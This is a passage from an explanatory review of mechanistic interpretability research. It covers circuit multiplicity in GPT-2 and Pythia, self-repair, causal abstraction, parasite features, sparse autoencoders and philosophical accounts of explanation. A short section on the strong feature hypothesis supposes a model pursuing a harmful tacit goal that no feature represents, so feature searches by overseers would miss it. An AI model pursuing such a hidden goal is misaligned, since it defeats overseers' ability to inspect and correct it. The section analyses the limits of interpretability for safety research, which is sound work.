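When they barred the search from using any of the three, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only after they divided the prompts into two groups, one where the answer is the first name in the sentence and one where it is the second. But the new circuits may be solving an easier task, because within each group a circuit could get every prompt right by always copying the name in the same position, without detecting that the other name occurs twice.

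### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found many different circuits for one task, but concluded that the circuits all carried out the same computation. (Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.) In the copying task they used, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue it with "D". The researchers wanted to know if models copy rare words differently from common ones. In each of five Pythia models, they searched for a circuit three times for each of five sets of words, which produced 75 circuits. Four of the sets differed in how often their words appeared in the training data, and the fifth was a mixture.

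At first the circuits did seem to be specialised. In the largest model, two circuits for words of different frequencies shared an average of only 36.6% of the connections in either one. Two circuits for words of the same frequency shared 38.5%, which is a small difference but a statistically reliable one. Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered:

- **Adding specialised connections.** They started with the connections common to all five sets of words and added those that appeared for only one frequency. In the largest model, this improved accuracy by 76 percentage points for words of that frequency and by 73 points for the others. The same number of random connections added one point.
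- **Using the shared core.** The connections common to all five sets did poorly alone in the largest model. But the connections that appeared for at least three sets closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million weights.
- **Swapping activations.** At the position where the model predicts the next word, they replaced the residual stream with one from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output changed to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the words in the two prompts were equally common.

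The swap test is weaker than it looks because it worked best in late layers (layer 21 of 24 in the largest model), where the model may already have computed the answer. It shows that the models store answers for rare and common words in the same form, but they could still have computed those answers in different ways. The test of specialised connections is more convincing, because connections specialised for rare words should not have helped almost as much with common ones.

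The shared core also contains parts that researchers already understood. In the largest model, it includes all 25 attention heads that behave like induction heads on this task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested their method on models they knew had two mechanisms, to check that it didn't always report one. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and look up the answer in a memorised table. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads in the later layers, while the table lookup relied on MLP blocks in those layers. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, whereas circuits from repeated searches on the same rule shared 79%. This time the specialised connections gave no benefit on the other rule.

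### Circuits that make different mistakes

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about IOI in GPT-2 small if they chose different but defensible settings. The settings, such as the type of ablation and the measure of success, all came from published software, and Mahale tested 15,840 combinations of them. Just under half of the combinations produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

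A fixed procedure turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Two randomly chosen settings led to different statements 73% of the time. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

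Mahale then checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly what chance would produce. For example, two circuits that are each right 72% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28 = 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

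Mahale's results are stronger evidence that an analyst can't rely on a single circuit than that GPT-2 small has several mechanisms. The full model almost never prefers the wrong name, so nearly all the circuits' mistakes must come from what they leave out. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest did little better than guessing. Two badly incomplete copies of the same mechanism could easily fail on different prompts.

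Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits agreed more often than Mahale's, on 78–93% of prompts in the four larger models, but they were also more accurate, with averages between 88% and 96%. Two circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on 79% of prompts if both were 88% accurate, and on 92% if both were 96% accurate. The higher agreement therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Mahale, and neither study shows that different circuits make the same mistakes.

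All three studies agree that searches return very different circuits for the same task. The disagreement is over what this shows about the model. Chen and colleagues believe that several mechanisms are active in the intact model. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because the searches could also be returning different parts of one mechanism. They relied mainly on a search that removes connections one at a time, and did not test searches with trained scores, such as the one Chen and colleagues mostly used.

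### Backup heads and counterweights

Having several circuits is different from having backups, like the heads that took over when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect, known as self-repair, for attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the parts of the model after the head partly made up for its loss, so removing one usually still had a small effect on the output. Self-repair also appeared in models of other sizes and families.

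Some self-repair may not involve a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that, in the IOI circuit, the heads that seem to compensate already counteract the name movers in the undamaged model. In an invented example, the name movers add 5 to the lead of "Mary", some later heads respond by subtracting 2, and everything else adds 1, for a total of 4. If we remove the name movers, the later heads stop subtracting, so the lead falls to 1. This drop of 3, when we might have expected 5, looks like partial repair even though no backup has switched on.

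Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are active during normal operation and so are not backups. Their main test can't establish this, because it runs each circuit with roughly 96% of the model's connections set to zero, which is far more damage than removing a few name movers. A circuit that passes might do the task in the intact model, or it might do it only when the rest of the model is disabled.

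Their removal test is also evidence against two independent circuits. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but the second circuit doesn't take over, and the model does no better than guessing. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or the damaged remainder of the model may overwhelm the second circuit's output.

### When two circuits are the same mechanism

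Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by a mechanism. If a mechanism is a particular set of connections, no experiment so far has singled out the one for IOI. Others may take a mechanism to be a computation, which several sets of connections can carry out, as both codings of the exclusive-or network did. On this view, a circuit explains a behaviour if it computes what the intact model computes, even if other circuits compute the same thing.

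Bayat Makou and colleagues have a good case that their 75 circuits share a computation. That claim is much harder to make for the three-connection IOI circuit. If this circuit works by lowering a name's score each time the name occurs, it differs from Wang and colleagues' account, in which the model detects the repeated name and turns attention away from it. The two accounts would then be rival explanations, and at most one could be the main reason why GPT-2 small answers "Mary".

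For some purposes, the connections themselves matter. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour needs to know every route by which the model can produce it, because disabling one of two routes would leave the other intact, even if both carried out the same computation.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a precise version of the second view. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two models, they create variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its method unchanged. If both models use the same method, the internal activity of a variant of the first model should be as similar to the second model's as it is to the first model's.

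They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average match was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. For IOI, models from the same family, GPT-2 or Pythia, matched much better than models from different families. However, the approach depends on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, which is uncertain if a task has many circuits.

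Whether a circuit seems unique also depends on the size of the components used to define it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for individual prompts in five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were similar across prompts for the same task, but also across unrelated tasks, largely because they used the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual MLP units were specific to a task but varied from prompt to prompt.

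Different circuits sometimes reflect different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences in the active and passive voice. For some pairs of IOI variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant in any of the three models they studied. Bayat Makou and colleagues would accept this failure to transfer as evidence of different mechanisms.

Different mechanisms may also show up in a model's behaviour. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, and ranked the connections in a model with two billion weights by their importance for each type. The rankings fell into about five groups, with problems that had a longer first number in one group and problems that had a longer second number in another. A model that used one method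 for both should do equally well on both, but its accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20 percentage points when the order of the numbers was reversed. This difference in accuracy is better evidence of separate mechanisms than low overlap between circuits alone.

### A stable circuit need not be the only one

A researcher can make a circuit more dependable by repeating the search and keeping only the connections that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees, at a confidence level the researcher chooses, that small changes to the set of examples won't change the circuit.

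Their method works as follows.

1. Make many smaller sets of examples by deleting each example with probability *d*.
2. Run the search on every set.
3. Keep a part if the searches include it more than a fraction *t* of the time, and exclude it if they leave it out more than a fraction *t* of the time.
4. Make no decision about the remaining parts, and leave them out of the final circuit.

Suppose *d* is 0.9, *t* is 0.95, and someone replaces five examples. The probability that a smaller set contains none of the five is 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.59, and in those cases the replacement has no effect. It can therefore change the result of at most 41% of the searches. If more than 95% of the searches included a part, more than 54% would still include it, which is a majority. In general, the guarantee holds for up to *r* changes as long as *d*<sup>*r*</sup> is at least 1.5 − *t*.

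In tests on GPT-2 small, this produced circuits with up to 80% fewer connections and equal or better accuracy. But a stable circuit need not be unique. If two circuits were equally good and the search always returned the same one, that circuit could receive a guarantee while the other was never found. The guarantee covers changes to the examples, whereas most of the variation Mahale found came from the method of analysis.

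### An experiment that would decide

Bayat Makou and colleagues say that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show whether a model has independent routes to an answer. The two IOI circuits found by Chen and colleagues, A and B, would be a good place to start. Researchers could keep the 96 shared connections and remove the 1,062 that belong only to A, then the 1,193 that belong only to B, and then both sets. The possible explanations predict different results:

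| What the intact model does | Remove A's own connections | Remove B's own connections | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses two independent routes | Little change | Little change | Large fall |
| Adds many small contributions | Partial fall | Partial fall | About the sum of the two falls |
| Uses A but not B | Large fall | Little change | About the same as removing A's alone |

The researchers should measure how far "Mary" leads "John" rather than accuracy, which could stay at 100% while the lead fell by half. They should also replace the removed signals with ones from other IOI prompts rather than with zeros.

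If removing A's connections had little effect, B might still be a backup that becomes active only after they are removed. To check this, the researchers could leave A intact and patch only B's connections, using signals from a sentence whose answer is "John". If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank, B would already have been contributing to the answer. If patching B had an effect only after A's connections were removed, B would be a backup.

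## Do the parts of a circuit have definite jobs?

Even if that experiment picked out one circuit, researchers would have only a list of connections. They may learn little more from it than that many parts interact, although the list would cover fewer parts than the whole network. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much one can learn by finding out which parts matter. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip, whose workings engineers already know in full.

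### The Donkey Kong transistor

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. Other researchers had photographed it under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated chip to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

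They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two. A neuroscientist who saw similar results in a brain might conclude that a part needed only for Donkey Kong was specialized for that game.

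The chip's transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that all kinds of programs use, so no transistor is specifically for Donkey Kong. Suppose one transistor passes the carry into the highest of an adder's eight binary digits. Without that carry, which is worth 128, the chip adds 100 and 50 and gets 22. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that does such a sum while starting up, removing the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. That finding would be correct and repeatable, but it couldn't be used to predict which other programs would fail. Someone who knew the transistor's job could predict that any program relying on that carry would go wrong.

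Recording from the chip was not much more informative. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, though Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct connection with brightness. Average activity in different regions had brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, much as researchers do when they look for population-level explanations. One signal followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are important to the chip, but finding them in the activity did not reveal how it computes anything.

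Engineers instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by using an arithmetic unit to add two stored numbers. That unit contains one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates. Single transistors enter the explanation only at the lowest level, as the parts of those gates.

Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation instead of running a game, which uses too many functions at once. Circuit researchers already do roughly this, using narrow tasks and pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Wang and colleagues also did more than remove heads, since they used the name movers' weights to check what those heads would output. The chip study is therefore a better argument against relying on ablation alone than against circuits in general.

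### From decoding information to finding a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare research on brains with research on artificial networks, and separate several claims that are easy to confuse. Applied to an attention head in a model that does the IOI task, the claims would be:

1. One can decode the repeated name from the head's output.
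2. The model uses information about the repeated name to choose its answer, though perhaps from somewhere else.
3. Changing this head changes the answer.
4. The head's output makes later heads attend less to the repeated name.
5. Earlier heads detect the repetition, this head turns attention away from the repeated name, and later heads copy the other name.

A researcher can show that a model's activations encode a property by training a simple classifier on them. Showing that the model uses the property takes separate evidence. Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that models encode linguistic properties even when the task they were trained on doesn't require them.

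Studies of human vision show the difference between finding information in a system and showing that the system uses it. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but Grootswagers and colleagues found in 2018 that only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. In a neural network, researchers can test whether the information is used by changing it, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count.

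Experiments on songbirds show why the third claim can mislead. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once. If researchers permanently destroy the same region, the bird has trouble singing for a while and then recovers, so the region can't be indispensable for singing. According to Hu and colleagues, sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive input from the region, and a researcher who tried only that would probably credit the region with a job that other circuits do. Removing a head from a language model can lead to the opposite error, because self-repair can hide the head's importance.

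To establish a part's causal role, researchers must say what operation it performs and predict what should change and what should stay the same if they are right. Wang and colleagues did this for the S-inhibition heads by changing the repeated name and its position separately. Removing the heads could not have shown which mattered more.

The fifth claim is about how the roles fit together. When a mouse has to wait before making a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain are active in a way that predicts the movement. In 2016, Li and colleagues tested whether each half keeps the plan for the movement by itself, both keep copies, or each needs the other. When they briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. They concluded that either half can keep the plan going and that the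 connection between them lets one restore the other, which studying one half alone could not have shown.

These distinctions also help us judge results on artificial networks. The IOI account supports the fifth claim for the model's main route to the answer, though it leaves out the influence of objects such as kisses and necklaces. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules for when individual weights matter support claims only up to the third.

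### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers use causal abstraction to test more formally claims about what the parts of a circuit do and how they are organised. Méloux and colleagues did this in their stricter test, where they swapped values in a network and in an algorithm. If certain parts of the network carry the algorithm's intermediate results, the same swap should change both outputs in the same way.

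Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Given two pairs of symbols, the answer is "yes" if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the symbols differ in the first pair, does the same for the second, and compares the results.

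A small network can do this for symbols coded as 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four units:

*p* = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), *q* = ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>), *r* = ReLU(*x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>4</sub>), *s* = ReLU(*x*<sub>4</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>).

The sum *p* + *q* is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, and *r* + *s* does the same for the second pair. The output is

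1 − ReLU(*p* + *q* − *r* − *s*) − ReLU(*r* + *s* − *p* − *q*),

which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose we propose that the first result of the algorithm, whether the first pair differs, is carried by *p* and *q* together. Here are three swaps:

| Original input | Input that supplies the activations | Units swapped | Algorithm's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | *p* and *q* | 0 | 0 |
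| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | *p* and *q* | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | only *p* | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, the first pair differs in both inputs, so the swap should change nothing. But *p* and *q* are now both 1, a combination that never occurs normally, and the network gives an impossible answer. The 16 possible inputs allow 256 swaps, and swapping *p* and *q* together gives the right result in all of them, so the pair of units has a definite job that neither unit has alone.

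In trained networks, the intermediate results rarely correspond to groups of units. In an earlier study, Geiger and others found no suitable groups in a network trained on this task, but they could match the network to the algorithm after rotating the activations of a layer. They trained the rotation until the swaps gave the predicted answers, a method called distributed alignment search. A researcher who saw only the mixtures *u* and *v* in the exclusive-or network would need a similar method to recover *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>.

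*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't always show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located. To establish that, researchers also have to assign each variable its own separate part of the network.

### Any algorithm for any network

Training the rotation gives the researcher some freedom in matching the algorithm to the network, and more flexible maps give more. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map from activations to the algorithm's variables can be any one-to-one function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task, which makes the test worthless. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that for every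 possible answer each layer has some pattern of activity that leads to it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

The reason is that no two inputs share the same activations, so the activations identify the input exactly. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore turn the activations after a swap into whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer, in which case the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

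Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tried to match Pythia models to an IOI algorithm whose one intermediate result is whether the name in the second clause is the first or the second of the two introduced earlier. Using a small reversible neural network as the map, they got a perfect match for models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, while a rotation came close only once training was complete.

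Flexible maps also hid differences between layers. When Sutter and colleagues used rotations on the task with two pairs of symbols, the match became much worse in the third layer, as if the intermediate results were harder to extract there. With a flexible map, all the layers matched almost equally well.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem around 1990. They argued that if the definition is loose enough, it is trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. Others, including David Chalmers, hoped to avoid this by requiring the system's parts to affect each other in the same way as the parts of the computation. The 2025 theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if researchers can define the parts however they like.

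One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Sutter and colleagues object that this assumes networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't for some concepts. Geiger and colleagues accept that small recurrent networks can use non-linear codes, but said in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with such a code in a pretrained large language model.

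In their main reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the output. But they deny that every such match explains much. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do in cases they haven't tried. If a child really compares the relations between symbols and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. A complicated map made to fit particular shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

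Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. The learned map for IOI did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem relies on an extreme form of overfitting, and that researchers should test whether a map generalises.

### A carry that the model does not use

But testing on new inputs doesn't catch every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found one in how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

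The model completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91, and "The sum of 18 and 11 is" with 29. The ones digits produce a carry in the first sum but not in the second. If some part of the model stores the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had looked for such a part using rotations and failed. Sutter and colleagues added a linear map of just two dimensions after the rotation, and the copying then worked well, even on sums they had not used for training.

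This can happen even if the model never uses the swapped quantity. In an invented example, *c* is 1 when the ones digits produce a carry and −1 when they don't, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Another quantity, *t*, is added to the answer and is normally 0. A researcher's map keeps *c* and replaces *t* with *b* = *t* − 5*c*. The swap then goes as follows.

1. For 27 + 64, *c* = 1 and *t* = 0, so *b* = −5.
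2. The researcher copies *c* = −1 from 18 + 11 and leaves *b* at −5.
3. To get back to the network's own quantities, the map computes *t* = *b* + 5*c* = −10.
4. The network adds −10 to its answer and outputs 81.

Every other swap works too because the map has connected *c* to *t*, even though *c* has no job in this network. With 3.5 in place of 5, the same swap would lower the answer by 7, which has nothing to do with carrying. Sutter and colleagues found that they could use the model's carry information to change answers by amounts other than ten.

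They call such a false match a parasite feature and give further evidence that this is one. In the two dimensions found by the map, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a direction at right angles to it changed the answer. When they applied the method to a real ability, choosing a singular or plural verb, the two directions coincided. Removing both dimensions from the model lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though self-repair could have hidden a larger effect.

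Sutter and colleagues conclude that passing the swap test is necessary for a part to have the proposed role, but not sufficient. The removal test adds evidence because it shows what the model does without the map. If the model relied on this part for carrying, removing it should have made the model worse at sums with a carry.

### Choosing the parts

A network's parts can also seem to have no definite jobs because researchers divided the network in the wrong way. The chip has a part for addition but none for *Donkey Kong*. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, compares the possible parts of a network, from single neurons to whole subgraphs, and finds advantages and disadvantages to each. Attention heads are few enough to test them all, but one head may do several things. Individual weights are very specific, but there are billions of them. Researchers began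 training sparse autoencoders and transcoders to find features mainly because many units respond to several unrelated things.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that researchers abandoned units too soon. Many earlier comparisons had used the output of an MLP block, which is the list of numbers it adds to the residual stream. Each of those numbers is a mixture of many hidden units, like *u* and *v* in the exclusive-or network. The hidden units, like *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, each pass through a separate non-linear function, so the network can benefit from using them separately.

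In a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. Most of the remaining gap between units and autoencoder features came from how researchers estimated each part's importance. With a better method, about 200 units nearly reproduced the model's preference between, for example, "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". Removing those units almost eliminated the preference. Circuits made of units were then about as small and faithful as circuits made of features, without the error terms that features leave behind.

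The paper also repeats the experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time in the chat version of the model. An automatic search returned 257 units, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way, but changing the sixth, "state", did not. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing just one unit in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

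This is good evidence that single units can have specific effects, but it doesn't fully show what each unit does. The last unit might raise the score of the capital or lower the score of the state, and either could cause the switch. The researchers also chose the 23 units by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. In the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 connections between units to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

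### Different features from the same activations

Units have an advantage over features because everyone who studies a network finds the same units, while the features depend on the autoencoder. Hu and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, say that autoencoder features are not a unique way to break down a model's activity.

The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on the size of its dictionary. Suppose a network represents colour and shape in perpendicular directions, and each property that is present has a strength of 1. A small autoencoder might learn "red" and "circle" as two features. A typical training penalty is the sum of the feature activations, which for a red circle is 1 + 1 = 2. A larger autoencoder has room for a single "red circle" feature, which points halfway between the two directions and has an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Both describe the network's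 activity perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty. Someone who looked only at the larger dictionary would think the network has a separate part for every coloured shape, when in fact it combines two properties.

Autoencoders with the same dictionary size can also learn different features. Hu and colleagues report that in 2026 Gerasimov and others compared autoencoders trained independently on the same activity and found that individual features could be unstable, while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. For example, one autoencoder might describe a plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Removing the whole plane would have the same effect in both cases, but removing one feature would not. A claim about the plane's job could therefore be true even though nobody could say which features the network "really" has.

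### The strong feature hypothesis

Some AI safety plans depend on the idea that a large enough catalogue of features would describe an entire model, so that people could search it for dangerous features. This idea requires two assumptions, which together make up the strong feature hypothesis. The first is that everything a network computes with has its own direction in activation space. The second is that people can understand what each direction represents without knowing how the rest of the network uses it.

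Researchers have plenty of evidence that networks represent many things as directions, such as Lindsey and colleagues' swap of "Texas" for "California". But however many directions they find, this doesn't show that networks represent everything that way.

The second assumption would fail for quantities that matter only inside a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, but the count may not represent anything in the input or output, so one has to read the loop to understand it. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and those texts would be a poor guide to such a count. Everyday concepts are a problem too, because it is not obvious whether "dog" is one feature, several features for different breeds, or a combination of simpler properties.

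The first assumption fails if networks have what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representations. A system has tacit knowledge if it behaves as though it knows something that no particular part of it represents. Suppose a chess program prefers one move to another because it has searched many moves ahead and found that the first leads to better positions on average. The program can be said to know that the first move is better, but its reasons may not be written down anywhere, since they consist of the whole search.

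Some knowledge probably has to be tacit. If a system could follow a rule only by consulting an internal statement of it, it would need another rule for applying the statement, and so on without end. At some point, its parts have to behave in the right way without consulting a rule. An explanation that ends with a feature can also leave out much of the mechanism. For example, "The model recognises Arabic with its Arabic feature" leaves open whether that feature responds to the alphabet, the grammar or both.

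For safety, the most worrying possibility is a tacit goal. Many animals behave much as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing in them represents that aim. A model as a whole could likewise pursue a harmful goal that none of its features represents, and someone searching for such a feature would find nothing.

These arguments show only that the strong hypothesis could be false. On the sceptical view, features are useful for exploring a model and for finding things it does represent explicitly, but a catalogue of them can't guarantee that nothing is missing.

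### The same job in different parts

Researchers can defend circuits without the strong hypothesis, as long as some parts, or groups of parts, have jobs that they can state and test. The best evidence for this is that some jobs stay the same when the parts doing them change. Hu et al. cite two 2024 studies, by Tigges et al. and Merullo et al., which found that the algorithms in language-model circuits remained fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components carried them out.

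Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat their choice of parts as a hypothesis and revise it if another level of description proves more stable. The chip is an easy case because engineers can build an adder in several ways and it remains an adder. In a language model, a different head might take over copying names later in training. Researchers would then have to find the new head, but they could use their account of the old one to decide what to look for.

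## What a satisfying explanation would have to contain

Knowing what a few attention heads do is not enough to explain a language model's behaviour, just as knowing what an adder does is not enough to explain how a chip runs Donkey Kong. Philosophers of science have long argued about what else an explanation needs, mostly with nerve cells, genes and gases in mind. Each of their main accounts requires something that the statement "the knowledge is distributed" lacks.

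### Parts, activities and organisation

Many philosophers think that explaining something means describing the mechanism behind it. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), philosophers have broadly adopted a looser version, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities, interactions and organisation are responsible for a phenomenon.

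In the greenhouse effect, for example, the parts are the sun, the Earth and the atmosphere. The sun emits visible and ultraviolet light, the Earth emits infrared, and certain gases absorb the infrared. Because the atmosphere surrounds the Earth, energy from the sun gets in but much of the heat can't get out. Gurnee and colleagues' account of line breaks has the same structure. The phenomenon is that the model breaks a line when the next word won't fit, and the parts include attention heads that compare the character count with the line width.

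A mechanistic explanation doesn't require each function to have its own location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a mechanism's components may be spread out, and that scientists who start by looking for a single location sometimes have to give up that search. A neural network with distributed representations can therefore still have a mechanism.

Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from an aggregate, which is just the sum of its parts. If 20 connections only added their contributions to the lead of "Mary" over "John", the lead would be an aggregate, and a list of contributions would explain it. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, the heads that detect the repeated name work by changing where later heads attend, so an explanation of the circuit has to specify which heads affect which.

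An explanation also can't just restate the phenomenon. Saying that a powder has a "hallucinogenic virtue" doesn't explain why it causes hallucinations, and saying that a model can add because it has learned arithmetic has the same fault.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished between explaining where something came from and explaining what it consists of. A rise in temperature explains why a balloon expanded. To explain how the heat expanded it, one has to say that the molecules inside moved faster and hit the rubber harder. Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study how networks learn leads to explanations of the first kind, about where a network came from.

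Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanism needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, which included channels in the cell membrane that open and close, but not the molecular machinery that opens them. Craver called the model a "mechanism sketch". Others replied that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not harm it. The IOI account is a sketch in Craver's sense, because it describes what the heads do but mostly not how their weights do it.

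### What if this had been different?

On James Woodward's interventionist account, an explanation has to show how the result would have changed if something else had changed. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire, which has the strength

*E* = λ / (2πε<sub>0</sub>*r*),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, *r* the distance from the wire and ε<sub>0</sub> a constant. Physicists derive this from Coulomb's law and the wire's shape. They can use the same method to work out the field if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plane. The wire's colour makes no difference to the field, so it doesn't belong in the explanation.

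Woodward also asks over what range of changes an explanation holds. The force in a spring is proportional to how far it stretches, but only until the spring breaks. Similarly, the rule "attend to the name that occurs once" holds for GPT-2 small when a sentence repeats one name, but not when it repeats both.

Michael Strevens would instead start with everything that influenced an event and remove whatever wasn't needed to bring it about. The exact path of a rock may affect how a window shatters, but not whether it shatters. For the same reason, his test would leave out the exact number of units in Green's example.

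One can answer many of Woodward's questions without knowing anything about a network's internal steps. Someone who knows only that Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing the city in its prompt can predict that a prompt about Oakland will lead to "Sacramento". But they can't predict what would happen if researchers left the prompt alone and replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features. To explain how a network works, one has to answer questions about changes inside it as well as changes to its input.

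A satisfying explanation also has to show how an internal change produces its effect, not just that it has one. A randomised trial can establish that a drug helps patients recover without showing how, and ablating an attention head is limited in the same way.

### Compression and Marr's levels

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher associated explanation with unification, which means accounting for the most facts with the fewest assumptions or patterns of argument. A common objection is that this doesn't separate explaining from predicting. For example, a falling barometer helps predict a storm, but the explanation is a change in air pressure.

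A related idea, from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, is that understanding data means having a shorter description from which one could reproduce them. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this idea in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They add that not every compression is an explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

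An explanation of a network has to compress the steps that lead to its answers, not just the answers. For example, "add the numbers and keep the remainder" correctly describes every answer the modular addition network gives. This description is shorter than an account of how the network uses angles and cosines, but it leaves out those steps.

The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar distinction when he separated three levels at which one can describe a machine that processes information:

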